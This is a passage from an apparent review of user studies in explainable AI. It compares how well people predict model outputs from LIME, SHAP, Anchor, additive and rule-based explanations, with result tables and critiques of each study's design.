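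Their simulators predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers someone's occupation from a short biography. The explanations included LIME's word weights, written justifications, and lists of concepts found inside the classifier, but not Anchor's rules. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was right on half of the test inputs.

On several data sets, a simulator scored above 70% with only a description of the task and the names of the classes. It had seen no predictions and no explanations. To reach 70%, it had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors:

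0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

A simulator can therefore appear to understand a classifier because the two make similar mistakes. Explanations raised the score only slightly for three of the four language models, and the pattern reversed for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. On film reviews, the simulator's predictions matched the true label almost every time, whatever explanation it received. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

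Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves and adjust their answers slightly when they see an explanation. The gains from explanations were clearest on a data set of emotions with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators could rely less on their own answers.

An earlier protocol, ConSim, gives the classes meaningless names such as "Class_0" to block this shortcut, so that the simulator has to learn what each class means from the examples and explanations. To test this fix, Poché and colleagues added an explanation that revealed nothing about the classifier except the real name of the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It beat every other concept-based explanation. The simulator could work out that Class_0 meant "surgeon" and then classify the biographies itself.

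They recommend using more of the classifier's errors as test items and including a baseline explanation that reveals only what the labels mean. An experiment with anchors would need the same precautions. The rule "if the biography mentions teeth, predict Class_2" reveals that Class_2 means "dentist", so a simulator could predict the right class even for biographies that the rule doesn't cover.

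## Experiments with SHAP and with interpretable models

A bank employee who sees the SHAP values of a few applicants has to generalise from them to learn how the model treats everyone else. In the loan model, all eight applicants' SHAP values suggest that lower debt always raises the score, but this is wrong for the four with a low income.

### Generalising from single predictions

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, observed how people form such conclusions. They trained a random forest to predict from seven features whether a borrower would default. Participants, most of whom had no practical experience with AI, saw a table of 16 loan applications with the model's predictions. Red and blue shading showed each feature's SHAP value. Participants could load another 16 applications or enter one of their own. A moderator supervised 40 participants, and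 107 crowd workers took part without one.

People rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points.

| Time of the rating | With a moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
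| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges the model's predicted risk would fall into, and in two, they chose which of three applications had the highest or lowest risk. The moderated group answered 2.85 questions correctly on average and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. All participants had seen SHAP values, so the results don't show how much of this small gain came from seeing them.

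The last drop in the ratings is unsurprising, since most people had just learned that most of their answers were wrong. The crowd workers' ratings hardly changed before then, which is more revealing. Neither describing the model nor answering questions about it made them notice how little they could predict. In the moderated group, ratings fell as soon as people had to write a description. These participants had also explored the SHAP values for longer, 9.8 minutes on average compared with 3.8 for the crowd workers.

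Six of the moderated participants described their thoughts aloud. They looked for unusual colours in the table, compared pairs of applications, and changed one feature at a time to see what happened. All six noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much this mattered. They remembered short rules, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another feature also affected the prediction. Some assumed that increasing a feature would always move the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. They also found it hard to decide when to generalise from an exception. Because everyone saw the same type of explanation, the study doesn't test the effect of an explanation's locality, form or length.

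### Predicting new cases from LIME and SHAP

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared SHAP with LIME. The participants had experience in machine learning or data science; 24 used LIME and 22 used SHAP. The model was a neural network that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. The researchers replaced the names of its five features with codes because people in a trial run had relied on their existing beliefs about things like crime rates.

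Participants studied explanations of three low-price homes, then answered questions about how the features affected the prediction for two new homes, which were shown without explanations. One new home was far from the model's decision boundary and the other was close to it. A correct answer scored 2 points, a wrong one −1, and "I do not know" 0. With SHAP, the average score fell from 8.18 for the home far from the boundary to 5.55 for the one close to it. With LIME, the averages were 5.42 and 6.00, which are not significantly different. The fall suggests that people found it harder to apply the earlier SHAP explanations to a borderline case. But the comparison uses only one home of each kind, and the two may have differed in other ways.

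In the next task, participants saw one explained home from each price class and had to predict the model's output for two homes that it misclassified. They were right in 15 of 44 cases with SHAP (34%) and 20 of 48 with LIME (42%). Random guessing among the three classes would be right 33% of the time. Jalali and colleagues then showed them explanations of homes near the decision boundary, including some that the model had misclassified, and asked the same questions again. Correct predictions rose to 23 with SHAP (52%) and 31 with LIME (65%). The extra examples may have helped, but participants may also have improved through practice, since the test homes were the same.

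The participants' comments suggest why SHAP was hard to apply. Each plot had its own scale, so a feature with a tiny contribution could still get a long bar. SHAP users also struggled to tell at what value a feature started to favour a class. LIME gives a range for each feature, such as 0.26 to 0.36, which provided its users with a threshold, but the ranges differed between homes of the same class, and many people found this confusing. Both methods explain single predictions with weights, so the experiment mainly compares two ways of computing and displaying weights. It doesn't compare local with global explanations, or weights with rules.

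### Changing the region and keeping the weights

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, varied locality while keeping the form of the explanation the same. Their model was a random forest that predicted house prices from the number of bathrooms, the living area, the building's grade and its age. Every explanation was a weighted sum of these four features and a constant, and each participant saw one of four types:

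- **Global:** one set of weights for all houses.
- **Subglobal:** one set for houses under 2,500 square feet and another for larger ones. A bathroom adds about $16,000 to the price of a smaller house and $57,000 to that of a larger one.
- **Incremental:** the same two groups, but the weights for larger houses appear as changes to those for smaller ones. For example, 1,000 square feet add $95,000 in a smaller house and a further $120,000 in a larger one. The method sets some of the changes to zero, so there is less to remember.
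- **Local:** separate LIME weights for each house.

Global, Subglobal and Local correspond to the three cells for weights in the earlier grid of locality and form. Local weights, unlike Subglobal weights, come without a stated region. In one Local explanation, an extra 1,000 square feet lowered the price by $18,000, a weight that a reader could not sensibly apply to other houses.

The explanations also differed in how closely they matched the random forest. The table shows their average error in thousands of dollars.

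| Explanation | All houses | Smaller houses | Larger houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 68.4 | 54.3 | 107.0 |
| Subglobal | 48.5 | 35.1 | 85.1 |
| Incremental | 53.8 | 41.3 | 87.7 |
| Local | 32.4 | 26.9 | 47.0 |

In the main experiment, 160 crowd workers each judged 30 houses. For each house, they first predicted the model's price without an explanation, which is a strict form of forward simulation. They then saw the explanation, including its estimate of the price, and predicted again. Finally, they saw the model's actual price. Bo and colleagues report the results mostly as comparisons between groups. The table gives people's average errors, again in thousands of dollars.

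| Task | Less accurate group | More accurate group | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model, explanation hidden | Global: 270.1 | the other three: 172.6 | 97.3 ± 13.0 |
| The same, larger houses only | Local | Subglobal and Incremental | 104.6 ± 13.0 |
| Predict the model, explanation visible | Global: 145.1 | the other three: 66.0 | 79.1 ± 13.0 |
| Predict the explanation's own estimate, explanation hidden | Global and Local: 231.6 | Subglobal and Incremental: 134.2 | 97.5 ± 34.6 |

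Contrary to Bo and colleagues' expectations, people who had seen only Local explanations of other houses predicted the model better than people who had learned a single set of Global weights. Bo and colleagues write in their summary that the understanding people gained from Local explanations did not carry over to unexplained houses. Their results support this only for larger houses, where people did better with Subglobal and Incremental explanations than with Local ones. Across all houses, people did about equally well with Local, Subglobal and Incremental explanations.

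The result does not show that global weights are inherently harder to use. If people had copied the Global estimate, their average error would have been about $81,000, assuming that the test houses, half of them large, resembled the rest of the data. Their actual error was $145,100. Copying the estimates from the other three types would have given an average error of about $54,000, so differences in the explanations' accuracy account for only about $27,000 of the gap between the Global group and the others. The Global group may have stopped relying on an estimate that they often saw miss the model's price. In a smaller study of 14 students, several participants objected that the same weights could not be realistic for every kind of house.

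Subglobal explanations worked better than Local ones on larger houses, which is consistent with the argument that people benefit from knowing where an explanation applies. But Subglobal users had only two sets of weights to learn, while Local users saw up to 30, so the experiment cannot show whether Subglobal users did better because they knew where each explanation applied or because they had less to remember. Incremental users were as accurate as Subglobal users and faster. The Global and Incremental groups took 46.8 seconds on average to predict a price without an explanation, compared with 55.7 seconds for the Subglobal and Local groups.

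Even the more accurate groups were off by about 29% of the average house price when the explanation was hidden. Every group received explanations, and everyone saw the model's price after each house, so some of what people learned may have come from those examples. The sample also excluded 336 people who failed questions that checked whether they could use the weights.

### Running a model by hand

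With an inherently interpretable model, people can work out a prediction from the model itself, without generalising from explained cases. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested how well people do this. They recruited 1,000 crowd workers and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units.

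The researchers created artificial data sets with two to five features, on which all three types of model reached 100% test accuracy. The models therefore gave the same answers on the test data but computed them differently. People saw the tree as a flow chart and filled in the arithmetic for the other two models step by step. This tests simulatability in Lipton's sense, because people could see the whole model.

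The researchers then changed one feature and asked people for the model's new output, a "what if" question that is a form of counterfactual simulation. People could see the tree or, for the other models, their earlier calculations, but this time had no blanks to fill in. As in Hase and Bansal's study, half of the changes altered the output.

| Model | Running the model (% correct) | "What if" question (% correct) | Both correct (%) |
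|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77 | 77 | 64 |
| Logistic regression | 64 | 62 | 46 |
| Neural network | 60 | 54 | 36 |

Someone who guessed separately on each question would get both right 25% of the time. On the "what if" question, the result for the neural network was not clearly better than guessing.

Trees were clearly easier than logistic regression on both questions, which favours rules over weights for global models. But the size of the advantage may depend on how the models were displayed. For logistic regression, Slack and colleagues had people add up the weighted features, put the total into the formula 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)), and check whether the result was above 0.5. The formula was unnecessary, because its result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero.

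Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer would need for each prediction. In one tree, an input that passed through five branches took 17 operations, and one that passed through ten took 32. People took longer when there were more operations for all three types of model, and some took over 30 minutes to run a neural network. But trees were the only type for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. The counts for the other two types varied less and did not overlap with each other, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the number of operations from that of the type of model.

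### What makes a readable model slow to use

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, tested the effect of length more directly with models that predicted apartment prices from two or eight features. Some people could see the model's calculation, while others had a black box. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), by Lage, Chen and colleagues, reports that the longer models and the black-box models were harder to simulate accurately. The two models' predictions for the 14 test apartments typically differed by about 2% and never by more than 12%, so the extra features themselves probably made the longer model harder to simulate. The benefit of transparency is less surprising, since a person who can see the weights can calculate the answer.

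Lage and colleagues varied the complexity of decision sets in more detail. The rules described which meals would please an alien or which medicines would cure one, so people could not rely on what they already knew. The rules stayed on the screen throughout. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a suggested one was correct, or said whether its correctness would change if one feature were changed. The table shows how many seconds each change in complexity added to the time people took to answer correctly.

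| Change to the decision set | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in the output of a rule | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining the concepts separately instead of writing them out in each rule | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of a relevant feature | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts slowed people down the most. Length had a smaller effect, which was clearly significant in only one of the two domains. Repetition had no significant effect in either. Lage and colleagues had expected separate definitions to save time by shortening the rules. In the loan model, a separate definition might read "a strong applicant has a high income and low debt", followed by the rule "approve strong applicants". The results suggest that people would be faster with the single rule "if income is high and debt is low, approve".

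None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty may have made them slower instead of less accurate. They also excluded more than half of the 900 people they recruited, mostly for failing practice questions, and analysed 367. Less skilled readers might have made more mistakes with the longer rule sets.

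A longer anchor may slow people less than these results suggest. Lage and colleagues lengthened the outputs of rules because people could quickly scan the conditions for relevant terms but had to read the whole output. An anchor can have many conditions, but its output is one word. Even with the whole model in view, people took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions about a changed feature than to make plain predictions, and they were less accurate.

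### Reading an explanation and trusting the model

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared six displays of local explanations and measured how well people understood them and how much they trusted the model. In the first study, 438 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, each saw one of the displays for seven loan scenarios. The researchers had trained the model on data in which 31% of men and 11% of women received a loan, so it was more likely to recommend loans to men.

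Two of the displays showed SHAP values, one as a stack of arrows (a waterfall plot) and the other as a single divided bar (a force plot). LIME used a bar chart, and a tool called ELI5 used a coloured table. Ceteris-paribus profiles showed, in one graph per feature, how the prediction would change if only that feature changed. The sixth display was an anchor.

| Display | Comprehension score | Perceived bias | Trust |
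|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchor | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The comprehension questions covered the model's prediction, the feature with the most predictive power, and the features that pushed towards yes or no. LIME, SHAP and ELI5 show all of this directly. An anchor does not rank its conditions or show which features pushed against the prediction, so its low score is largely due to the choice of questions. No question asked for the model's output on a new applicant, which Anchor's rules are meant to help with.

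LIME's score cannot be attributed to how it calculates weights either. Kaufman and colleagues gave all the displays the same feature contributions wherever possible, usually those from SHAP, so that only the design would differ. The study therefore varies the form of the explanation but not its locality, and it measures how well people read a display rather than how well they can predict a model.

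People who understood the explanations better tended to trust the model slightly less (correlation −0.28). Perceived bias accounted for most of this link, since people with higher comprehension scores noticed more bias, and those who noticed more bias trusted the model less. When Kaufman and colleagues controlled for perceived bias, comprehension no longer had a significant effect on trust. In a follow-up experiment, people trusted a fairer model more. Lower trust was therefore a reasonable response to this model, and the result doesn't imply that good explanations generally reduce trust.

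People's own judgments of how well they understood the model correlated only weakly with their scores (0.33). This agrees with the results for satisfaction ratings in Hase and Bansal's study and in the study of text detectors.

### Reading the curves of an additive model

None of these experiments tested how well people can predict the output of an explainable boosting machine from its shape functions. The closest comparison in Slack and colleagues' study is logistic regression, which also adds up one contribution per feature. With an explainable boosting machine, people would read each contribution from a curve or table instead of multiplying a value by a weight. This might be easier when there are few terms, but for each pair term they would have to look up two values together.

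In the furniture experiment by Chen and colleagues, people saw an additive model's terms for one item, but not the model's shape functions. The shape function for length would have shown whether greater length raises the predicted price, provided the model had no pair term involving length.

Ceteris-paribus profiles look more like shape functions. For an additive model without pair terms, and before any conversion to a probability, a feature's profile is its shape function moved up or down by a constant. These profiles had one of the two lowest comprehension scores in Kaufman and colleagues' study, but people had to infer each feature's importance from how much its graph varied. The questions did not ask how the prediction would change with a feature, which the graphs show directly.

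The shape of the curves may also affect how easily people can use them. Bo and colleagues describe an earlier method, COGAM, that counts the visual pieces a reader must take in from an additive model's curves. It then smooths some curves and replaces others with single weights, which makes the model easier to read but somewhat less accurate.
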